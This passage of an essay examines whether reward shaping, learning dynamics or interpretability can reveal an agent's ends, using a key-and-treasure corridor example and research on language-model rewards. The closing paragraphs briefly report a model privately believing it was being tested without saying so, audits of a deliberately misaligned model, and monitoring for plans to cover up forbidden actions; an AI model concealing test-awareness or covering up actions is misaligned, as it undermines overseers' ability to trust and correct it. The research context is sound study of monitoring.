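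The mistake can be much less harmful if people judge clips by regret and the learned rewards attach to actions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages, so a method that assumes people count only the reward inside the clip will learn the optimal advantage A* and treat it as the reward. For a person with the treasure reward, A* is the deviation reward. The choices can't reveal the error, because a person with the deviation reward who counted only the reward inside the clip would make the same ones.

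An agent trained on the exact advantage still behaves correctly, since this is shaping with Φ = V*. This holds for any discount factor the agent uses, because the best action in every state earns 0 and no action earns more. The agent fetches the treasure even though the learned reward for doing so is 0.

Slight errors in the learned numbers can change what the agent does. Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, so the highest learned number in a state may not be 0. Suppose the method learns the deviation reward plus 1.5 on every step. Going and opening then earn 1.5 each, and waiting earns 0.6. Fetching the treasure earns 1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.85, but waiting forever earns 6, so the agent never opens the door. An agent that took the action with the highest learned number would still go and then open, because adding the same constant to every number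 doesn't change which is highest.

Knox and colleagues found that without discounting, an agent's behavior depends on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever and has no reason to finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task, even when the person would want it to continue. In 1,080 runs on small grids, they compared agents that planned ahead using the learned numbers with agents that chose the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

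One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This gives the method a fixed point of comparison and moves the highest number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that tried to get people to choose by a particular rule. Even when people had been trained to choose by regret, a method based on the assumption that they counted only the reward inside each clip could learn reward functions that led to good behavior. Adding comparisons that helped to fix the constant led to near-optimal behavior more often.

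Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the methods they discuss, people compare single responses, developers fit a reward function to the choices, and training maximizes the reward for each response without counting later turns of the conversation. The fitted numbers may be advantages, which already take later turns into account. If they are rewards instead, it is unclear why training should ignore those turns. The training procedure is the same either way, so we can't tell from a high score for a chatbot's clarifying question whether people liked the question for itself or for the better answer they expected to follow.

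## Does the way an agent learned reveal its ends?

We often explain what people do by how they came to do it. A child who played the piano for hours before anyone praised her probably enjoys playing, while one who began only when her parents paid her to practice may want the money. An agent's training could reveal its ends in the same way. Shaping changes how fast an agent learns, so two agents that end up behaving alike may have learned differently.

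How an agent learns depends as much on what it expected at the start as on its reward. An agent with the key reward can learn in exactly the same way as one with the treasure reward that started out expecting more from holding the key. If we stop all rewards after training, the two agents react differently, but the difference may appear only at the points where each used to receive its reward.

### Learning the corridor from scratch

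Q-learning is a standard method for an agent that doesn't know its environment in advance. The agent keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step from s to s' with reward r, it calculates an error:

δ = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'.

The first two terms are what the step turned out to be worth, and the last is the table's prediction. The agent then adds αδ to its estimate for the action it took, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Nothing follows T, so its value stays at 0.

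Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α = 1, and the agent happens to go and then open. Under the treasure reward, the step from S to K produces an error of 0 and the step from K to T an error of 10. On the second trip, the new estimate at K produces an error of 9 on the step from S to K, and going then has a higher estimate than waiting for the first time. Under the key reward, the first step of the first trip produces an error of 9, so going has the higher estimate right after that step. Under the deviation reward, going and opening both produce errors of 0, and the agent learns only from waiting (an error of −0.9) or walking back (an error of −1.9).

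The gap would be wider in a longer corridor. If 20 rooms separated the start from the treasure, the treasure agent's estimates would spread back by one room per trip, whereas a potential that rose steeply enough toward the treasure would reward progress in every room on the first trip. Watching the errors seems to be an excellent test if we know that every estimate started at 0. The first error is then the reward for the step, so we could read off the whole reward function.

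### An extra reward or a higher expectation

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that two learners with different rewards can update their estimates identically. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaped reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives the original reward. If they have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their estimates.

The proof is by induction. Before the first experience, neither table has changed. Now suppose that after some number of experiences, every entry has changed by the same amount, ΔQ(s, a), in both tables. On the next step, the error for the learner with shaping is

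r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s', a') + ΔQ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a)

and the error for the learner without shaping is

r + γ max[Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + ΔQ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a).

Since Φ(s') is the same for every action in s', we can move it outside the maximum, and the two expressions become identical. Both learners therefore make the same change again.

In the corridor, the potential that produces the key reward is 10 at K and 0 elsewhere. The table compares two agents. The first has the key reward and starts with estimates of 0. The second has the treasure reward and starts with estimates of 10 for both actions at K.

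| Step | Error with the key reward, starting from 0 | Error with the treasure reward, starting from 10 at K |
|---|---|---|
| S to K | 9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| K to T | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |

The result requires a fixed potential and a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. To conclude that the learners also behave alike, Wiewiora assumes that they choose actions using only the differences between the estimates in a state. Most common rules do this, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, usually taking it but occasionally acting at random, and Boltzmann choice. One learner is then as likely as the other to choose any given action, so in the same environment they are equally likely to have any given series of experiences.

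So the same learning could come from either an extra reward or a higher starting expectation. The extra reward resembles a desire, and the higher expectation resembles a belief. Someone who finds a winning lottery ticket is delighted before any money arrives because of what they believe the ticket will bring, while a collector of lottery tickets might be just as delighted by the ticket itself. The resemblance is imperfect because an estimate of 10 at K is only a prediction of how much reward will follow and contains no information about doors or treasure. But the estimate functions like a belief here because it makes the agent pursue the key for what comes later.

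Learning depends on both the potential and the starting estimates, so a good potential can fail when the estimates don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25 × 25 grid with V* as the potential, which should be ideal guidance. The agents learned quickly when the estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, the agents had not learned the best route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates are too high, every action turns out worse than predicted, so the agent has to keep trying all of them. If they are too low, whichever action the agent happens to try early can look best, even if it is poor.

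Designers who set up the table know the starting estimates and could infer the reward from the errors, but they don't need to because they chose the reward. The test would be more useful for an animal or a person, but no one set their starting expectations to zero.

### Why an ideal learner gives nothing away

Shaping affects learning even though it doesn't affect the best policy. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain this effect as a correction to what the agent knows. An agent that has never reached the goal has no reason to expect more from states near the goal than from distant ones. A reward for getting closer makes up for this missing knowledge.

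One approach treats learning itself as a decision problem. The state includes everything the agent has observed, and a policy for this larger problem is a method of learning. An ideal learner uses the method with the highest expected return, counting the reward it gives up while exploring.

Their example is a caterpillar on a weed that supplies 21 units of food per step. Moving to a nearby bush uses up 5 units. The bush has a 10% chance of supplying 150 units per step, and otherwise supplies nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420. Checking the bush, and coming back if it is empty, is worth about 600, so the ideal caterpillar checks the bush.

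Suppose we add shaping with a potential of 1,000 at the bush and 0 at the weed. The caterpillar gains 950 for crossing to the bush, loses 50 for each further step there and loses 1,000 if it goes back. These amounts cancel, so it still compares 600 with 420. With a potential of −1,000 at the bush, it would explore in the same way. Lidayan and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping never changes which method of learning is best, even if the potential depends on everything the agent has observed. They assume the agent knows the shaping rule from the start, so the added rewards give it no new information about the world.

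An ideal learner therefore explores the same way under the treasure reward and the key reward. Shaping changed how our Q-learners learned because their estimates started at 0 whatever the reward was. If the agent with the key reward had started with estimates of −10 at K, to allow for the penalties ahead, it would have learned exactly like the treasure agent that started from 0.

### Agents that adjust their policy directly

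Policy-gradient methods don't choose actions by comparing entries in a table. The policy has adjustable parameters, and after each action the method changes them to make that action more or less likely, depending on the return that followed. The update for one step is

G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the return from that step on and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action a more likely.

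Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every return that starts in s. This doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all the actions sum to 1. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so the effects of subtracting the same amount from every action's return in a state cancel on average. Researchers often subtract such an amount, called a baseline, because a good choice makes the updates less erratic.

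For example, suppose one parameter controls how strongly the coin-tossing agent in K favors opening the door. When the two choices are equally likely, opening adds half the return to the parameter, and walking back subtracts half the return. Under the treasure reward, the average return is 10 after opening and about 5.8 after walking back. Opening therefore raises the parameter by 5 and walking back lowers it by about 2.9, for an average rise of about 1.04. Under the key reward, the average returns are 0 and about −4.2. Opening then leaves the parameter unchanged and walking back raises it by about 2.1, so the average rise is again about 1.04.

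Someone who could watch each update would see that the two agents learn quite differently. The treasure agent comes to favor opening mainly by opening the door, while the agent with the key reward learns only from walking back. However, the treasure reward with a baseline of 10 at K would produce exactly the same updates as the key reward. An observer who doesn't know the baseline therefore can't tell the two rewards apart, and neither can one who doesn't know the Q-learner's starting estimates.

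Potential-based shaping has a practical use in language models. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied models that learned to imitate written answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under their assumptions, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token equals the token's reward plus the change in value it brings. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, so training on these logarithms gives the same average update as training on the reward, and the designers don't have to estimate the values.

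Li and colleagues then subtracted the corresponding number computed with a half-trained version of the model, partly because the raw logarithms favor short answers. In one example, the resulting reward was low for a wrong digit in an overtime pay calculation. The low reward is useful for training, but the digit might have scored badly in its own right or because it made a correct answer less likely.

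Many training methods turn the reward into a shaped reward as a matter of course. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from the signal

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

where V is the agent's current estimate of each state's value. They point out that this is the original reward shaped with Φ = V.

Once an agent in the corridor has learned the best policy and its values, the signal is therefore the deviation reward, whatever reward the agent was trained on. For example, walking back gives −10 + 8.1 − 0 = −1.9 under the key reward, and also −1.9 under the treasure reward. The method turns both rewards into the same numbers, then uses those numbers to change the policy.

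Early in training, the estimates are usually wrong, and a signal based on one step can push the policy in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues also add the signals from later steps, multiplying each by γλ for every step of delay. With λ = 0, only the first signal is used. With λ = 1, the sum is the full return minus V(s), which is correct on average even if V is wrong, but varies a lot. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk and got the best results with λ between 0.96 and 0.99.

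When λ is below 1 and the estimates are wrong, the key reward and the treasure reward can produce different average updates. But if the treasure agent's estimates start higher by Φ, its signals again match the key agent's.

### Neural networks and limited training

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* claims an equivalence whose conditions *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes as "unrealistically strict". That criticism seems too harsh for agents that learn with a table, since the usual ways of choosing actions satisfy the conditions, but it is fair for neural networks.

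In a table, the estimate for K stays at its starting value until the agent does something at K. A neural network calculates all its estimates from shared parameters, so learning about S can change the estimate for K before the agent has been there. Müller and Kudenko mention this as a reason not to tune a potential to a network's starting estimates. A high starting expectation can therefore fade before the agent reaches the state, whereas a shaping reward arrives every time the agent takes the step. In principle, an observer could use this difference to tell an extra reward from a higher expectation, but they would need to know how learning in one state changes the network's estimates for others.

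Agents with shaping-equivalent rewards can also end up different because their training is limited. Müller and Kudenko added constants to the potential, which changes the reward for each ordinary step without changing which states the potential favors. On a grid where only the goal earned a reward, agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched their starting estimates.

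On a grid where every step gave a reward of −1, even with the right constant, some agents learned very quickly while others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time. Their potential was large and negative, so resetting it to 0 at the end of an episode produced a large reward wherever the agent was.

They got a similar result with a neural network in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. Only two of the constants they tried produced agents that solved the task reliably. The better one canceled the penalty of 1 per step.

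Lidayan and colleagues used the same environment to compare ways of rewarding the car for moving away from the bottom of the valley. A plain bonus for distance taught it to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back to build momentum. A potential based on the farthest point reached worked better, since rolling back no longer lowered it.

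These experiments show that an agent's behavior after training can depend on which shaping-equivalent reward the designers used. But an agent that fails to reach the goal may just have learned less, so its failure does not show that it was pursuing something else.

Designers can also let the potential change during training, and then no choice of starting estimates reproduces its effect. The best policies can still stay the same, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential as the agent trains. Bahrpeyma says it is still unresolved how quickly a shaping reward can change without making learning unstable.

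In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current value estimates, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. They prove that a learner that stores its estimates in a table settles on correct choices if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). They also prove that no fixed potential has the same effect throughout training.

With η = −0.5, the corridor agent first gets a reward of 10 for opening the door. This reward grows with the agent's estimates until it reaches 20, but the agent's best policy stays the same throughout. If the current reward identified the agent's ends, those ends would change with every update.

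The proof does not explain the method's success with neural networks. With γ = 0.99, it covers values of η only up to about 0.005, but Adamczyk and colleagues tried much larger values on 40 Atari games and found that about 2 worked best overall.

### Stopping the rewards

We can tell the trained agents apart more simply by stopping all rewards and seeing where their predictions first fail. Suppose the agents have learned the correct values and continue to learn, and each now goes and then opens the door for a reward of 0.

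| Reward in training | Error from S to K | Error from K to T |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure reward | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Key reward | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Deviation reward | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

The agent trained on the deviation reward has no error until it deviates from the plan. If it waits at the start, it predicts a loss of 0.9 that doesn't occur, so its error is +0.9.

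The agents soon act differently, so we can tell them apart without seeing their errors. With α = 1, after one trip without reward, the key-trained agent's estimate for going falls from 9 to 0. Its estimate for waiting is still 8.1, so next time it stays at the start. The treasure-trained agent's estimate for going is still 9, so it takes the key again. But its estimate for opening the door has fallen to 0, so it walks back with the key.

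Bricking up the door did not separate these agents, because the full key reward includes penalties that offset the 9 for taking the key. Stopping all rewards removes those penalties too, but the agents' estimates at K still differ by 10. This test therefore also separates the two learners that had identical errors throughout training. Once they have the key, the learner with the key reward expects no further reward, while the one that started with higher estimates still expects 10.

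We shouldn't conclude that one agent wanted the key and the other wanted the treasure. Suppose two builders both work to support their families. The first builder's client pays when the builder signs the contract, and the second's pays when the house is finished. If both clients stop paying, the first builder notices at the signing and the second at the end of the job. This tells us when each builder expected the money, but it doesn't show that the first signs contracts for the sake of signing.

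The comparison fits if the reward is something that the agent receives and wants, as the builders want money. Both agents then have the same end and differ only in when they expect to achieve it. The reward might instead represent how much the agent likes the key itself. In that case, stopping the reward means removing the liking, and an error of −9 at the key is evidence that the agent used to like it. The error is the same on both interpretations, so we would have to know what the reward represents before we could use the test to identify an end. (Some theories of desire give learning from reward a special role, and would take the history of rewards more seriously.)

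The test also needs an agent that keeps predicting rewards. A policy-gradient method may use value estimates during training, but the finished policy can choose actions without them. If we stop both the rewards and the training, such an agent keeps taking the key and opening the door. It registers no prediction errors, whichever reward it was trained on, so the test leaves open whether it wants the key or the treasure.

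Even where the test works, it can give the wrong answer about the agent's history. Suppose we train an agent on the treasure reward and then subtract 10 from both of its estimates at K. Its choices stay the same, because the difference between the estimates for opening the door and walking back is still 1.9. If we now stop all rewards, its first error is −9 at the key, although it was never rewarded for taking one. The test result depends on the agent's stored estimates, which anyone with access to the table could read directly.

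## Can the inside of a trained agent reveal its ends?

The agents trained on the treasure reward and the key reward behave alike, but Q-learning leaves a different table of numbers in each. Looking inside may therefore tell them apart when watching their behavior can't, just as opening two clocks that keep the same time shows which runs on a spring and which on a battery.

If an agent stores correct Q-values, we can calculate its reward function from them without ambiguity due to shaping. But the numbers that distinguish the treasure reward from the key reward don't affect what such an agent chooses, and many agents, including language models, don't need to store them. Researchers have found representations inside neural networks that influence what a network pursues, but these findings don't show whether the network pursues it as an end or a means.

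### Calculating rewards from Q-values

For an agent that acts optimally, the value of the next state is the best Q-value there. We can therefore run the formula for Q backward, subtracting the discounted value to find the reward:

expected reward for a in s = Q*(s, a) − γ × expected max Q*(s', a')

The table applies this to the corridor.

| Action | Q* (treasure reward) | Reward recovered | Q* (key reward) | Reward recovered |
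|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
| wait | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 |
| open | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| return | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 | −1.9 | −1.9 − 0.9 × 9 = −10 |

We get back the two reward functions we started with. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, the Q-values determine the reward function except for S'-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action. The same is true of the Q-values of any other policy, such as the coin-tossing agent's, if we subtract the value of the next state under that policy.

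The calculation is reliable only if we use the agent's true discount factor and the agent has finished learning. If we assumed a discount factor of 0.8, we would calculate a reward of 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1 for taking the key, and wrongly conclude that the treasure agent had a small liking for keys. After a Q-learner's first trip with the treasure reward, its estimate for opening the door is 10 and its other estimates are still 0. The formula then gives 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 for taking the key, which would suggest that the agent hates keys, but it just hasn't learned yet that they are useful.

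### A difference that affects no choice

The agent never uses the part of the table that gives us this answer. Shaping doesn't change the advantages, so the tables differ only in the states' values, which shift all the numbers in a state by the same amount. At K, one agent compares 10 with 8.1 and another compares 0 with −1.9. Both find that opening the door is better by 1.9, and that difference is all they need to choose, even if they make random mistakes.

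Similarly, suppose one diving judge gives every dive four points less than another judge does. If each judged a whole competition alone, the same divers would win medals.

In the last section, we subtracted 10 from both of the treasure-trained agent's entries at K, and its choices stayed the same. But we would calculate the key reward from the edited table. An engineer who wanted smaller numbers could store only the advantages, and the table would then match that of an agent trained on the deviation reward.

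Someone might reply that the level is still a fact about the agent, even if it affects no choice. Whether a difference that affects no choice could be a difference in ends depends on what it is to want something, which the next section discusses. But first we should check whether another part of the agent could use the level.

### What could use the level?

Learning uses the absolute size of the Q-values, which is why the agents reacted differently when we stopped all rewards. A trained agent could also use it to decide when to stop. Suppose a robot has a battery manager that shuts it down whenever its best Q-value falls below 5, because there is too little left to gain. With the treasure reward, the best Q-value is 9 at S and 10 at K, so the robot fetches the treasure. With the key reward, the best Q-value is 9 at S and 0 at K, so the robot takes the key and then shuts down.

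The level now affects behavior, but the manager uses it only to gauge how much reward is still to come. As with the two builders, that doesn't show what the robot pursues for its own sake. If the designer lowered the threshold at K from 5 to −5 to match the shaping, the robot would fetch the treasure under either reward.

Planning also uses values. Butlin's talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, on whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad, discusses Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Its value network evaluates possible future positions and so affects which moves the program makes, even when the program is no longer learning. Butlin contrasts this with a deep Q-network, a neural network that outputs a Q-value for each action. The network produces these values at the end of its evaluation and doesn't use them in further computation.

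The level of AlphaGo's value estimates matters because its designers made only the result of the game count. If we lowered the network's estimate for one position, the program would tend to avoid that position. If the program also counted rewards along the way, we could lower the estimates for some positions and raise the rewards for reaching them without changing its play.

Some planning programs, such as DeepMind's MuZero, do predict rewards and values separately. Suppose the agent in the corridor predicts the reward for each step and plans to the end of the episode, so that it chooses using only those predictions. We could then test whether a prediction drives its choices by setting it to 0.

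| Prediction set to 0 | Treasure reward | Key reward | Deviation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for taking the key | No change | Indifferent at S | No change |
| Reward for opening the door | Indifferent everywhere | No change | No change |

This is the best evidence so far, because the predictions that distinguish the agents also affect what they do. When the door was bricked up, the key agent still predicted the penalties that offset its reward for the key. Here, we remove one prediction and leave the rest unchanged. If we instead replaced every prediction from the treasure reward with the corresponding one from the key reward, the agent's plans would stay the same.

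The test requires an agent that makes a separate prediction for each reward. Like the test in which we stopped all rewards, it does not show whether the agent wants the events or the reward itself.

### Networks that store only preferences

Many agents store neither Q-values nor predicted rewards. A policy network takes in the current state and produces a score, called a logit, for each action. The logits determine the action probabilities by the Boltzmann rule from the section on mistakes, with logits in place of advantages and 1/τ in place of β, where τ is the temperature.

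As before, adding the same number to the logit of every action in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. To act like the agent from that section, a policy network with τ = 1 needs a gap of 0.9 between its two logits at S and a gap of 1.9 at K. The logits at S can be 9 and 8.1, or 100.9 and 100.

In Q-learning, the rewards eventually determine the level of each entry, because the agent corrects an entry that is too high or too low. Methods that train a policy network through its probabilities alone don't correct the level of its logits. The network may also never receive the reward as an input. Butlin points out that a simple network of this kind processes its input and acts before the reward arrives, and the reward then only changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it processes later inputs.

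Language models work in the same way. They choose the next token by computing a logit for every token in their vocabulary. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat this as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action simply adds its token to the text. There is no discounting. They show that we can read the logits of any language model as the optimal Q-values for some reward function, if the model also earns a bonus for unpredictability. The value of a text is then

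V(s) = τ log (the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/τ) over all tokens a)

and the reward for adding a token is Q(s, a) − V(s'), where s' is the longer text. (Training often includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, which adds a further term but doesn't affect the argument.)

The level of the Q-values is arbitrary here, unlike in the similar calculation that separated the treasure reward from the key reward. Suppose we subtract 10 from every logit the model computes just after writing the word "key". The model still writes exactly as before, but the value of the text ending in "key" falls by 10. The calculated reward for writing "key" therefore rises by 10, and the reward for whatever comes next falls by 10. Rafailov and colleagues identify this free shift in the logits with the potential in potential-based shaping. The logits, like the model's behavior, therefore determine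 the reward only up to shaping.

Planning ahead doesn't help determine the level of a language model's logits. Rafailov and colleagues show that if a search scores possible continuations of a text by the rewards along the way plus the value of the final text, it chooses the continuation to which the model gives the highest probability, because the intermediate values cancel. They tested such a search with a model that summarized Reddit posts. Keeping five candidate continuations at a time raised the model's win rates by 10–15% against summaries that people had preferred. With more candidates, the summaries became far too long and the win rates fell.

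### Rewards recovered from language models

A researcher who wants to name one reward function has to choose among all those that differ by shaping. Rafailov and colleagues use direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's choices between whole responses without first fitting a separate reward function. They define a token's reward as τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. This reward is the optimal advantage, so the method always gives the counterpart of the deviation reward.

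In one example, they altered a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changing a salary offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The recovered rewards changed mainly at the tokens in the two false statements. As with the wrong digit in the overtime calculation, we can't tell whether these tokens scored badly in their own right.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related proposal that every model trained to predict text already contains a general-purpose "endogenous reward", which we can calculate from its logits. The proof assumes that nearly optimal writers produced the training text, so the reward describes what such writers would be aiming for. We still need a rule to set the reward's level.

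*LC-ERD* (2026) offers such a rule, which is to choose the reward function with the smallest norm among those that fit. This gives a unique answer, but we have no reason to think that the smallest reward function describes an agent's ends. In the corridor, minimizing the sum of the squared rewards for the four actions gives about −0.86 for taking the key, −0.96 for waiting, 0.29 for opening the door and −1.07 for walking back. None of our agents trained on these rewards, and they would make the treasure agent seem to dislike picking up the key.

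Others use the logarithm of a token's probability as its reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) finds that this encourages trivial text and corrects for it by comparing a specialist model with a general one. The lack of a bonus for unpredictability would explain this bias. With the bonus, an agent given this reward would write just as the original model does. Without it, the agent does best to produce the likeliest text it can, which is often bland. So the "reward" found inside a model depends on what we assume about how the model chooses.

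In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a known training reward from the outputs of models trained on it. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then looked for a reward function that favored the trained models' outputs over toxic outputs from before the training. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with about 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Training new models with the recovered rewards reduced toxicity about as much as training with the original reward.

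For the smaller model, the recovered reward averaged 11.06 for non-toxic sentences and 1.07 for toxic ones. For the larger model, the averages were 7.10 and −18.63. As with clips of equal length, comparing pairs of outputs can't reveal a constant added to every reward, so the sign of a reward means nothing. These averages therefore don't show that the smaller model slightly likes toxic text or that the larger one hates it. Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight reward functions that performed similarly well for the smaller model, some of which mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They see this variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences, but some of it may only reflect where each reward function puts its zero.

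In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) represent the ambiguity with a probability distribution over reward functions. Each reward function is a weighted sum of features from the language model's internal representation of a text. They divided the comparisons into five rounds and updated the distribution after each. For a model with about a billion parameters, the distribution narrowed in every round. A new model trained on the average reward from the first round avoided toxic words by producing repetitive or broken text. Rewards from later rounds worked about as well as the original reward.

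More evidence can rule out reward functions that would lead to bad behavior. (Splitting the evidence into rounds adds no information by itself, since exact Bayesian updating gives the same result from one large batch.) But Bou and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action, so they learn which responses earn more reward, not when the reward comes along the way, which is how the treasure and key rewards differ. Their distribution could shrink to a single point without helping to distinguish those two rewards.

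### Does training make an agent seek reward?

An agent trained with rewards may contain no reward function. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward builds up certain habits of thought in an agent, and that the agent need not want reward or even represent it. Turner cites reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the view that reward represents terminal preferences. For example, designers can add a reward of 9 for the key without valuing the key itself.

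In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a trash can. The robot's network is processing information about trash as it acts, so the reward strengthens computations such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". Thoughts about reward are strengthened only if they helped produce the action, and there is no special reason to expect such thoughts early in training. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can foresee that pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons. If it already aims to put trash away, it has reason to avoid that.

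Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't show they will want reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the agent gets a reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people care about many other things. Some learning methods are proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores enough to find every large reward. Turner points out that people can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never trying it.

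The essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the world. According to the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A clear example is an agent built to plan for the highest predicted reward. A simple training method could also produce a network that has learned to plan or to seek reward, especially if it trained on many tasks that had little in common except giving rewards. Turner accepts that broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward, but expects other aims to form first and remain stronger.

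Some networks can use reward as information. Butlin describes algorithm distillation, in which a network receives a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards, and can link the rewards to what came before them when it chooses its next action. So the claim that a network never encounters its reward is true only of some designs.

de Font Reaulx describes two demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people: it should provide the signals that drive learning, and it should be what a person is trying to achieve. On Turner's account, reward in a policy-gradient agent meets only the first demand. This has a surprising consequence for the corridor. As we saw, shaping doesn't change the average update to the policy when the method uses full returns. If reward affects the agent only through such updates, then training on the treasure reward and training on the key reward should tend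 to build the same computations. We might still find that the agent treats the key as a means, but we couldn't explain that by which of the two rewards it received.

### What researchers have found inside networks

Even if reward leaves no trace of itself, a network might represent the things it pursues. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such a representation in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. They found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a grid of activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. By editing these activations, they could partly control where the mouse went.

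This is good evidence that the network uses the position of the cheese to choose its moves. It doesn't distinguish reward from value, because the network would need that position whether it was rewarded on arrival or, as we imagined for CoinRun, a little at each step. The mouse also had nothing to do in these mazes after it reached the cheese, so the cheese couldn't have served a later goal.

A better test would use a network that fetches a key and then a treasure. We could edit the network so that it assigns no value to the treasure and see whether it stops fetching the key, then edit the key's value and see whether it stops pursuing the treasure. If only the first edit had an effect, the value it assigns to the key would seem to depend on the value it assigns to the treasure. But the first edit would have to change only how the network values the treasure. If it changed the network's prediction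 of where the door leads, we would just be repeating the test of bricking up the door, which can't distinguish the treasure reward from the key reward.

There is some evidence that language models represent things as good or bad. Butlin points to research by Oscar Gilg on these representations, which affect which tasks a model chooses and how it detects errors. They seem to come more from the model's portrayal of a character than from reinforcement learning. They also don't separate reward from value, since something can be represented as good only because of what it leads to, as when people think well of a dentist's appointment they wouldn't want for its own sake.

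Researchers can now also translate a network's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, rewarding the pair more for better reconstructions. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with such descriptions than without them.

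This method could, in principle, directly show whether an agent treats something as an end or a means. If the description of an agent's activations at S were "get the key to open the door and reach the treasure", that would be evidence that the key was a means. For an agent with the key reward, the description at K might instead be "open the door to avoid walking back". However, training rewards descriptions for making reconstruction possible, whether or not they are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. There may also be no reasons to describe, because a small policy network can go to the key and open the door without representing why.

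Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text in its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey adds that investigations of bad behavior often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. Such an investigation can succeed without separating reward from value, because a plan to cover up a forbidden action is worth catching whether the model wants the cover-up for its own sake or for what it makes possible.

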